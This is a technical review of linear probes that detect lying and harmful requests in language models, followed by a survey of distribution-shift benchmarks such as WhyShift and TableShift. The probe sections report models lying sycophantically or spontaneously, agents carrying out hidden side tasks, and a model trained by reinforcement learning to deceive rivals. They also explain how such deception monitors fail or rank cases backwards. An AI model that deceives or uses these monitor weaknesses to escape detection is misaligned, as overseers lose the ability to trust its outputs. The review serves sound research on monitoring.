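A linear probe is the clearest current example of one linear classifier used on several domains. The network stays fixed, as in the experiments on frozen image features, so training only fits a weight vector. Developers often apply that vector to text that differs from the labelled training examples, as Google DeepMind does with its probes for Gemini. Researchers can also write labelled statements for as many domains as they like and compare source-only, pooled and target-trained probes on the same features.

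### How researchers train a probe

A language model represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. To train a probe for false statements, a researcher has to:

1. Run labelled true and false statements through the model.
2. Pick a layer and record the vectors it produces.
3. Reduce them to one vector x per statement, for example by taking the last token or averaging over all tokens.
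4. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights w and offset b that best predict the labels from w·x + b, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Choosing the layer by accuracy on the target would use target labels, which a source-only probe is supposed to do without. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) avoids a similar leak within a single task by fitting the probe on one third of the data, choosing the layer on the second third and testing on the last. The chosen layer changed with the random seed on 10 of the 16 models.

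Probes are usually scored by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. AUROC depends only on w, because b shifts all scores equally, so a probe can have a high AUROC on the target and still classify poorly at the threshold chosen on the source. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set the thresholds of four probes that detect harmful requests so that each flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in its training set. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a second benchmark.

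A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of cases at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They used Llama-3.3-70B and true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (about Frodo or Peter Pan, for instance) and ethical. They also built two datasets of lies:

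- *Sycophantic lying*: the model first answers a science question on its own. A user who claims to be an expert then proposes an answer to the same question, and the model agrees. Its reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's first answer, and as honest if it matches.
- *Expectation-inverted lying*: the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement is then what the user asked for and counts as honest, while a true statement counts as a lie.

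| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | about as high as the best single-domain probe |

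The researchers chose the layer and probe type that transferred well among the five truth types, so the figures for pairs of those types may be slightly optimistic. They did not use the two lying datasets to make this choice.

If we use 1 − AUROC as a proxy for error, the excess error from sharing is close to zero, because the pooled probe does about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. The excess error from missing target labels is roughly 0.4 for sycophantic lying. The parabola example shows the same pattern in a less extreme form. Ying and colleagues also conclude that poor transfer between two domains does not show that they lack a common direction, since training may have failed to find it.

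Because the pooled probe succeeds on expectation-inverted lying, the activations must linearly encode some relevant feature besides whether the statement is true and whether the prompt asks for dishonesty. With only those two features, the probe would fail. The second is the same for every statement in the inverted dataset, so it cannot change their ranking, and any weight on the first that ranks ordinary statements correctly would rank the inverted ones backwards. The additional feature could be whether the statement is what the user asked for, which always agrees with truth on ordinary facts.

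### One vector need not mean one concept

A vector that works on every domain can still combine unrelated features. Suppose one feature separates true from false statements about geography but is 0 for all statements about logic, while another feature does the reverse. A probe with weights (1, 1) on these features would classify both domains perfectly, although they share no feature, and would fail on a third domain with a feature of its own. The pooled probe of Ying and colleagues was trained on labelled examples from every test domain, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the domains share a feature.

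To separate shared from domain-specific directions, one study fitted a probe on data pooled across domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each was accurate across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a benchmark about insider trading. After removing these directions and others shared by only some domains, the study still found directions that were accurate on one domain and close to chance on the rest.

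A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting activations along most of the domain-specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, but shifting them along the general direction made correct answers slightly less likely.

Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all of the variation in transfer by comparing weight vectors. For a source-trained vector w_A, a target-trained vector w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, they computed

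w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC between pairs of domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it ignores differences in directions where the data hardly vary. When two probes rely on near-copies of the same feature, as may happen with the image classifiers in the previous section, the ordinary cosine can be 0 while the weighted cosine is close to 1. Computing w_B requires target labels, so a developer without them cannot use this measure to predict transfer.

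### Training on other kinds of lie

A developer who has labels for many domains but none for the target domain can train one probe on all the labeled domains together. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six datasets, five of them from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850, which closes nearly half of the gap.

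More varied data does not always help. Al Zami and colleagues also computed a direction without labelled lies, by taking the model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and subtracting its average activations when it played honest ones. The direction computed from role-play questions in all ten question families had an average AUROC of 0.881 on Liars' Bench, compared with 0.911 for the best single family. However, picking that family required labels from the benchmark, so a developer could not have relied on getting the higher figure.

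*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has the largest pooled training set so far, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehoods. Probes trained on it were tested on AI agents with a hidden side task, a setting absent from the training data. At each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Similar follow-up questions make up most of the training set, so adding one also makes the new domain more like the training data.

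Accuracy kept rising as the training set grew to its full size. The smaller training sets included all 28 families, so the experiment shows that more examples help but doesn't test whether more variety would.

On most of the larger models, a linear probe averaged over several layers was within 0.05 AUROC of more complex probes. But on Kimi K3, the linear probe reached 0.89, while the two best probes reached 0.98. A small neural network that read the same token as the linear probe reached 0.94, so nonlinearity may account for about half of the gap. The rest may come from reading more tokens and combining layers.

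Transfer can also be better in one direction than in the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told spontaneously, because a scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous lies. The 0.918 is somewhat inflated because it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best on the spontaneous lies.

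Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces than instructed lies do, so a probe that can detect those traces also detects more obvious ones. Another suggestion is that the noisier labels of spontaneous lies make the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. Developers mostly need to detect spontaneous lies, but instructed ones are easier to collect.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

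When a user asks for a fact, the true answer is also the expected one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines this overlap in a game where the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In trials with an ally, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either. Jayabahu calls this problem *perfect aliasing*.

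A version with two features shows what can go wrong. The first feature is the true bit, coded as +1 or −1. The second is the prescribed answer, coded as +2 or −2 because the model represents it more strongly. When the bit is +1, the input is (1, 2) with an ally and (1, −2) with a rival. When the bit is −1, all signs flip.

| Weights | Score with an ally, bit +1 | Score with a rival, bit +1 | AUROC for truth with rivals |
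|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): truth only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1): prescribed answer only | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 2): a mixture | 5 | −3 | 0 |

All three classifiers label every ally trial correctly. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights produces a multiple of the mixture, because the larger feature gets the larger weight. This probe labels every rival trial incorrectly. If the true bit were the larger feature, the inputs would be (2, 1) and (2, −1), training would produce a multiple of (2, 1), and the score with a rival would be 4 − 1 = 3, which is correct. Whether the probe transfers therefore depends on the scale of the features, and the ally trials don't show which case applies. Adding an equal number of rival trials labelled with the true bit reduces the weight on the prescribed answer to zero.

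In ally trials, the labels "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so training on either gives the same probe, and more ally trials would not help. In rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered every rival trial falsely. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, so they ranked them almost entirely backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true bit was still linearly readable. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so part of the gain could come from the extra data. Reversing the ally-trained probes would also have given an average AUROC of 0.994, but labelled rival trials would have been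 needed to find out that they had to be reversed.

Aliasing does not always lead to reversal. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on ally data scored 0.815 and 0.969 in these models.

Aliasing can also make a model appear to have changed when only the probe has. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Retraining a probe on the ally trials of each version gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, while one fixed probe from another version stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on the ally trials, but the retrained probe scored 0.080 on the rival trials and the fixed probe scored 0.986, so one classifier did work on both sets of trials, but accuracy on the ally trials could not identify it.

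Because the prompt states the secret bit, a probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than a conclusion the model reached. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. However, this version does not reproduce the main result with an inferred bit, because the model deceived rivals less reliably.

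### Earlier probes on role-play data

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for similar confusions in eight earlier probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question once as a normal assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant says.

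In the basic test, each answer appears after the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the character's prompt. The stricter test puts both answers after the character's prompt. A third test uses arithmetic questions with a formatting instruction. The correct answer always breaks the instruction, for example by using round brackets instead of square ones, and the wrong answer always follows it.

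The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for the new probe of von Klinski and colleagues and a selection of the earlier ones.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Same true statements after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
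| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The training set explains the result in the second row. It has the same statements under both labels and only the instruction differs, so the probe can only learn to recognise the instruction or its effects. This helps little when both answers follow the same prompt.

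On the formatting test, nearly all the earlier probes scored well below 0.5, which suggests that they partly measure whether a reply follows instructions. The one exception scored 0.956 but was reversed on other tests. Following instructions cannot fully explain the results, because the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored 0.901 on the stricter role-play test, where the false answer is the one that follows the prompt.

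For the new probe, the researchers added training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled each reply by whether it was factually correct. They did this to separate truth from obedience in part of the training data, so the perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. The 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters with false beliefs. But other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two related tests, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

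The two studies also define lying differently. When a prompt asks for false statements, Ying and colleagues count a false reply as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie. A probe that is right about such a reply by one definition is therefore wrong by the other. This is concept shift caused by the labelers, who must agree on a definition before a shared classifier can exist.

### A shared template can look like transfer

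*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect transfer between subjects in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experiment used 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on lies about any one of these subjects had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

However, every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that only detected the fiction game would also score 1.000 in all six combinations, because the prompt formats stayed the same when the subject changed between source and target. Nyoma acknowledges this. The result therefore shows that one direction separates the two prompt formats across subjects, but that direction may have nothing to do with deception.

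The AUROC was at least 0.965 in every layer, which is a further reason for suspicion. A signal this strong from the first layers on probably comes at least partly from the words of the prompt. In the game with the secret bit, the bit was readable by layer 4 when it was stated, but only after layer 16 when the model had to work it out.

Changing the format is a better test. Nyoma used a method for transferring probes between models and found an average AUROC of 0.933 on other model families, and 0.821 when the way of eliciting lies also changed. A shared template is less likely to explain the second figure.

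Researchers can also hold the wording of the replies fixed. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though they have been shown to know them. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so flagging every such denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore selected 190 replies that all consisted of the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. On these replies, three of their role-play directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72. Many random directions did at least as well, and the top 2.5% of them scored above 0.733.

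Another direction did better, at 0.793. The researchers computed it by comparing two sets of questions, ones the model could answer and ones nobody could, both followed by the same denials. But the lies and honest denials in the test still answered different questions, so differences in topic may have raised the score.

A simpler control is a classifier that sees only the text. Tsatsos trained probes on four language models using XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On kinds of prompt held out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text-only classifier fell to 0.64. The probes therefore detected more than words on XSTest, but on OR-Bench their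 advantage almost disappeared for one model. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the safe OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful.

### When the model under the probe changes

Developers update their models, which changes a probe's input features even if the text stays the same. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning models came from *distillation*, here further training on text written by a stronger model. On XSTest, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

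The successors' activations separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models' did, so it is more informative to compare the old probes with newly trained ones. Compared with a new probe, reusing the old one lowered the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033. Changing the prompts from XSTest to OR-Bench had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24 on the same base models. Some of that drop may be due to harder prompts, since Tsatsos did not train a probe on OR-Bench for comparison.

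The probes kept working even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A rotation of this size should reduce a probe's performance only slightly. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the distance between the classes by cos θ. For the largest distilled model, θ was 30.5 degrees and cos θ was 0.86, which would lower the AUROC from 0.958, the figure for a newly trained probe, to about 0.93. The reused probe scored 0.942, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

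This design shows that one weight vector can work for related models. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives similar evidence for a different property, a text's authorship. Its authorship probes lost little accuracy between base and post-trained versions when applied to the tokens of the text itself.

Post-training can still make transfer between domains harder. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes for base and chat models on ordinary facts, then tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of two Llama models but 0.62 and 0.59 for the chat versions. After an update, an old probe may therefore stay accurate on familiar data while its excess error from missing target labels grows on a kind of lie that nobody has tested.

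Separately trained models are a harder case because their features have no common coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activation vectors of the same length, but probes moved directly from one to the other performed at chance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* addresses this with a fixed set of several hundred example texts, called anchors. For each input, the method computes the angle between the model's activations for the input and its activations for each anchor. These angles form a new feature vector whose entries refer to the same anchors in every model. A developer can then train a linear probe on the angles from one model and use it on the angles from another.

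The table gives average AUROCs for three tasks: recognising correct answers to trivia questions, recognising unsafe replies, and predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct. For a new model, the researchers picked the probe that transferred best among the other models, without using labels from the new model.

| Task | Same model and data | New model | New data | New model and new data |
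|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Unsafe replies | 0.912 | 0.850 | 0.779 | 0.724 |
| Maths solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.753 | 0.705 |

On average, new data lowered accuracy more than a new model did in all three tasks, and changing both lowered it most. Results varied widely, though. For unsafe replies, changing both gave 0.796 going from one dataset to the other and 0.651 going the opposite way. Anchors seem to help with new data. When the model stayed the same, ordinary maths probes fell to 0.630 on the second maths dataset, while anchored probes reached 0.753.

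The shared classifier is linear only in the angles, which are a nonlinear function of the activations. Successful transfer here therefore does not mean that the models share a direction in their activations.

A probe can also fail on a model that contains the relevant information. The maths probes scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model's own labels reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS therefore had usable information about correctness that the weights learned from other models did not capture. The experiment did not include a probe trained on GPT-OSS and the other models together, so it cannot show whether one classifier would have worked for all of them.

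## Benchmarks of naturally occurring shifts

The experiments so far show that some pairs of domains have a good shared classifier, but not how often the relation between input and label changes when the data come from another hospital, state or year. The benchmarks WILDS, DomainBed, TableShift and WhyShift supply most of the evidence on this question.

### How researchers built the benchmarks

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects shifts that arise from the way people gather data. In FMoW, for example, the source contains satellite images from 2002 to 2013, and the target contains images from 2016 to 2018. In Camelyon17, the target contains tissue samples from a hospital that is not in the source and stains and scans its slides differently.

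In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on Camelyon17. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Source training therefore sometimes produces a good shared classifier for these hospitals, but a developer can't use source accuracy to identify which models those are.

DomainBed is mainly a fair test of training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) assembled its seven image datasets and compared nine methods under the same conditions, including the same random search over settings. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the 2020 state of the art on all seven datasets. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) follows the same procedure and reports that the published code and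 random seeds do not reproduce the published DomainBed results. Very small differences between methods therefore probably mean little.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. The tasks come from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation. One is to predict whether a person voted, with the American South as the target and the other regions as the source. Another is to predict whether a child has high blood lead levels, with the domains split by household poverty.

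*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on TableShift. The models are networks pretrained on many tables, and they classify new rows using labelled source rows as context, without further training. On three tasks, AUROC dropped by 0.003 to 0.060 from source to target, with the largest drop for blood lead and the smallest for voting. Models pretrained on real tables scored higher on both domains than models pretrained on artificial ones, but their drops were no smaller. The third task, on the repayment of home loans, has only 278 people in its source test set. At that size, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.03, so small drops on this task may be noise.

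Such a drop does not measure the excess error from sharing one classifier or from lacking target labels, because the target may be harder to predict. If lead levels were less predictable in poor households, even a classifier trained on those households would have a lower AUROC there.

WhyShift comes closer to measuring the two excess errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built it from three US census datasets and two traffic datasets, mostly with different states or cities as domains. They compute the *relative regret*, which is

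(target error of the source-only classifier ÷ target error of the target-trained classifier) − 1.

If the source-only classifier misclassifies 28% of the target data and the target-trained classifier misclassifies 20%, the relative regret is 40%. The 8-point difference is the sum of the two excess errors.

Liu and colleagues first applied this measure to five tabular benchmarks often used to compare demographic groups, with the largest group as the source and the smallest as the target. In one, the source was white men and the target was non-white women. The relative regret was small in all five, which suggests that the relation between features and label was similar in both groups. It was larger for the pairs of domains they selected for WhyShift.

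### Splitting a drop into two causes

A classifier can lose accuracy because the target contains more of the inputs it finds hard, or because the same inputs now have different labels. WhyShift separates these causes with a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The idea is to compare source and target labels on a reference mix of inputs that are common in both domains. If p(x) is the density of an input in the source and q(x) its density in the target, its weight in the reference mix is proportional to

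p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

For example, suppose a classifier predicts income for two groups of workers.

| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Error with source labels | Error with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 80% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Farm workers | 20% | 80% | 20% | 35% |

The source error is 12% and the target error is 31%, a difference of 19 percentage points. The formula gives each group half of the reference mix. The calculation then goes from source to target in three steps:

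1. Changing the inputs from the source to the reference mix, with source labels, raises the error from 12% to 15%.
2. Changing the labels on the reference mix raises it from 15% to 25%.
3. Changing the inputs from the reference mix to the target, with target labels, raises it from 25% to 31%.

Changed labelling therefore accounts for 10 of the 19 points, or 53%, and changed inputs account for the other 9.

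Liu and colleagues applied this method to 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed labelling accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, according to their results section, although their introduction gives 80%. It accounted for more than 60% of the drop in 70.2% of the pairs.

The shares depend on the reference mix. In the example, changed labels account for 7 points, or 37% of the drop, when measured on the source's mix of workers, and 13 points, or 68%, when measured on the target's. A pair with a share near one half could therefore move from one side of one half to the other under another reasonable choice of mix. The method can also miss concept shift. If a kind of input occurs only in the target, its labels can't be compared across domains, so the method counts any errors on it as an effect of changed inputs.

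One classifier may still do well on both training and deployment data when the method attributes most of the increase in error to changed labelling, because p(y|x) can change without changing the best decision. For example, if 90% of engineers have a high income in one state and 70% do in another, the best rule in both states is to predict a high income for every engineer. The method still attributes the entire increase in error to changed labelling.

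Later work by overlapping teams covers more data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses 7,650 pairs, which is the number of ordered pairs of the 51 domains in each of the three census datasets. It again finds concept shift more prevalent than covariate shift, and reports the reverse for image data. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, reaches the same conclusion about tabular data.

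### Why missing variables matter more in tables

A table records only some of the facts that determine the label. Let c be a relevant fact that the table omits. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, c) · p(c|x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of c. Even if p(y|x, c) is the same everywhere, p(y|x) changes whenever people with the same recorded features differ in c from one place to another.

Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, 70% of managers who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of those who do not. If 95% of Californian managers and 20% of Puerto Rican managers are fluent, then 68% of managers in California and 38% in Puerto Rico earn more than $50,000. For a classifier that uses only occupation, the most accurate prediction for managers is therefore above $50,000 in California but not in Puerto Rico. If the classifier also uses fluency, the same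 rule is most accurate in both places, because adding fluency turns concept shift into covariate shift.

Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico, and they attributed 89% of the loss to changed labelling. The differences were concentrated among university-educated people in fields such as business and education. Suspecting that language mattered, they added each person's English proficiency from the census database, and the drop shrank to 2.1 points. Adding the same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so a variable that explains the shift to one place may be irrelevant for another.

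They also added labelled data on Puerto Ricans to the training set. With five standard methods, including logistic regression, adding 250 people from the affected group improved accuracy more than adding 250 people drawn at random.

Image recognition usually has fewer missing variables because people label each image by looking at it. If an annotator could see that a photo shows a zebra, the pixels contain enough information to identify it. The same image should therefore have the same label in every domain, unless annotators make many mistakes or follow different conventions. But a linear classifier on top of a network may still face concept shift if the network's features omit something the annotator saw.

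### Accuracy on the line

Without target labels, developers usually choose the model with the highest source accuracy. This works if models that do better on the source also do better on the target. Miller and colleagues tested whether they do by plotting target accuracy against source accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks.

On most of the shifts studied, models' source and target accuracies lay close to a straight line after both were transformed with the *probit* function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The fit is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and a later reproduction of its test set, and 0.984 for the satellite images of FMoW. For iWildCam, where the target photos come from new camera traps, it was 0.881 for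 pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Classical methods such as logistic regression followed the same line as deep networks. Longer training or more source data usually moved a model along the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a similar pattern to predict target accuracy from unlabelled data.

A perfect line means only that source accuracy ranks the models correctly by target accuracy. Suppose a shift lowers the probit of every model's accuracy by 0.5. A model with 80% accuracy on the source then has 63% on the target, one with 95% has 87%, and one with 99% has 97%. R² is 1, but every model loses accuracy. The lines in Miller and colleagues' data also differed from the diagonal, where source and target accuracy are equal. Even a perfect line cannot show whether a model trained on target data would do better, since all the models learned from source labels.

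Camelyon17 was one of their exceptions. Target accuracies still ranged widely after they averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced this range but did not eliminate it.

WhyShift has more exceptions. The table shows seven shifts that Liu and colleagues chose to represent different mixtures of causes. The accuracy drop and its decomposition are from one tuned model, while R² is calculated across 22 training methods with 200 settings each.

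| Source and target | Accuracy drop, points | Share from changed labelling | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house: Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Length of taxi rides: New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance: Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Severity of road accidents: California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
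| Public health insurance: 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income: younger to older Californians (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The line fits best in the two cases where changed inputs dominate. In the simulated shift, 80% of the source came from people under 25 and 80% of the target came from older people. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, so it can fall a lot without any concept shift, although some of that drop may be because older people's incomes are harder to predict.

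The table has only seven cases, so it is weak evidence for an exact relationship between R² and the share due to changed labelling. The accident data has the lowest R², yet changed labelling accounts for a smaller share there than in four other rows. The table does show that choosing a model by source accuracy is much less reliable for some tabular shifts than for most of the image shifts that Miller and colleagues studied.

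Loza and colleagues conclude from their three TableShift tasks that source and target performance remain related in tabular foundation models. The relationship was limited on the home loan task, where all the models had source AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74 and the two that did best on the target were only moderately good on the source.

Models with higher source accuracy can even be less accurate on the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. It also proves a lower bound on the target error of a linear classifier under such conditions. Roughly, a classifier that fits mislabelled examples may have to put weight on irrelevant features. This does little harm on data where those features barely vary, but it can cause many errors on a target where they change.

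### Averages that hide failing groups

A benchmark may also show accuracy on the line only because it averages over different kinds of target example. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches the target data for subsets where the pattern does not hold, and found such subsets in several widely used benchmarks. The examples in each subset also had something meaningful in common, which makes it less likely that the search picked them out by chance.

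According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for diagnosing chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average accuracy there was high. To see how this can happen, suppose model A is more accurate than model B on the source, and the target contains two groups of patients.

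| Target patients | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (75% of patients) | 80% | 82% |
| Group 2 (25% of patients) | 95% | 75% |
| All patients | 84% | 80% |

Three quarters of the patients would be slightly better off with model B. Model A is better on average only because of its advantage in the smaller group, and that average makes choosing by source accuracy appear right.

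These results weaken one common interpretation of accuracy on the line, that features which help on the source but hurt on the target are rare in practice. Such features may be common but affect only some target examples.

Developers with labels from both domains can test for failing groups directly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents statistical tests that look for subgroups whose accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount, then check whether a shift in particular variables can explain the drop. The tests limit the rate of false alarms in large samples, which matters because some subgroups will have low accuracy by chance if enough are examined. They work mainly on tabular data, but some of them also detected accuracy drops on the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments, using 768 numerical features per comment.

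### Causal and invariant predictors

The effect of a cause may stay the same when other things change, as in Storkey's example of the smoking ban. This suggests training classifiers only on causes of the label. In theory, a predictor based on the causes has the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features, provided that the data include every direct cause and the process that produces the label does not change. These conditions are strict, and a predictor with the lowest worst-case error may still do poorly on the shifts that actually occur.

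Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tabular tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used medical and social research to sort the features of each task. For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, they classed 4 of the 25 features as clearly causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features added others such as obesity and exercise, which affect diabetes but may also change in response to a diagnosis. They classed six features, including high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

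In all 16 tasks, models with access to all the features had the highest accuracy on both source and target, within the margin of error. In 7 of the tasks, models restricted to clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Their accuracy fell at least as much from source to target as that of the models with all the features, except on one task, where it fell less because they always predicted the most common label.

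Five tasks had features that were effects of the label. Adding these features to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five, even though a model that used only the effects was no better on the source than always giving the same answer, and did extremely badly on the target in two of the tasks.

One likely reason is that non-causal features can stand in for missing causes. If a table omits English proficiency, the language a person speaks at home may carry some of the same information. Leaving out that feature because it is not a cause could then make concept shift worse. Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation for tasks where the domains differ only in how common each kind of case is. The best predictor is then the same in every domain, so it makes sense to approximate it with every available feature.

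A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), points out that several of the causal features showed concept shift, while some of the non-causal features had a stable relation to the label. It argues that the experiment shows that the assumptions of causal theory do not hold in these data, not that causal predictors fail when those assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt had also said that their results do not contradict the theory. The practical conclusion for a developer choosing features for a similar table is the same either way.

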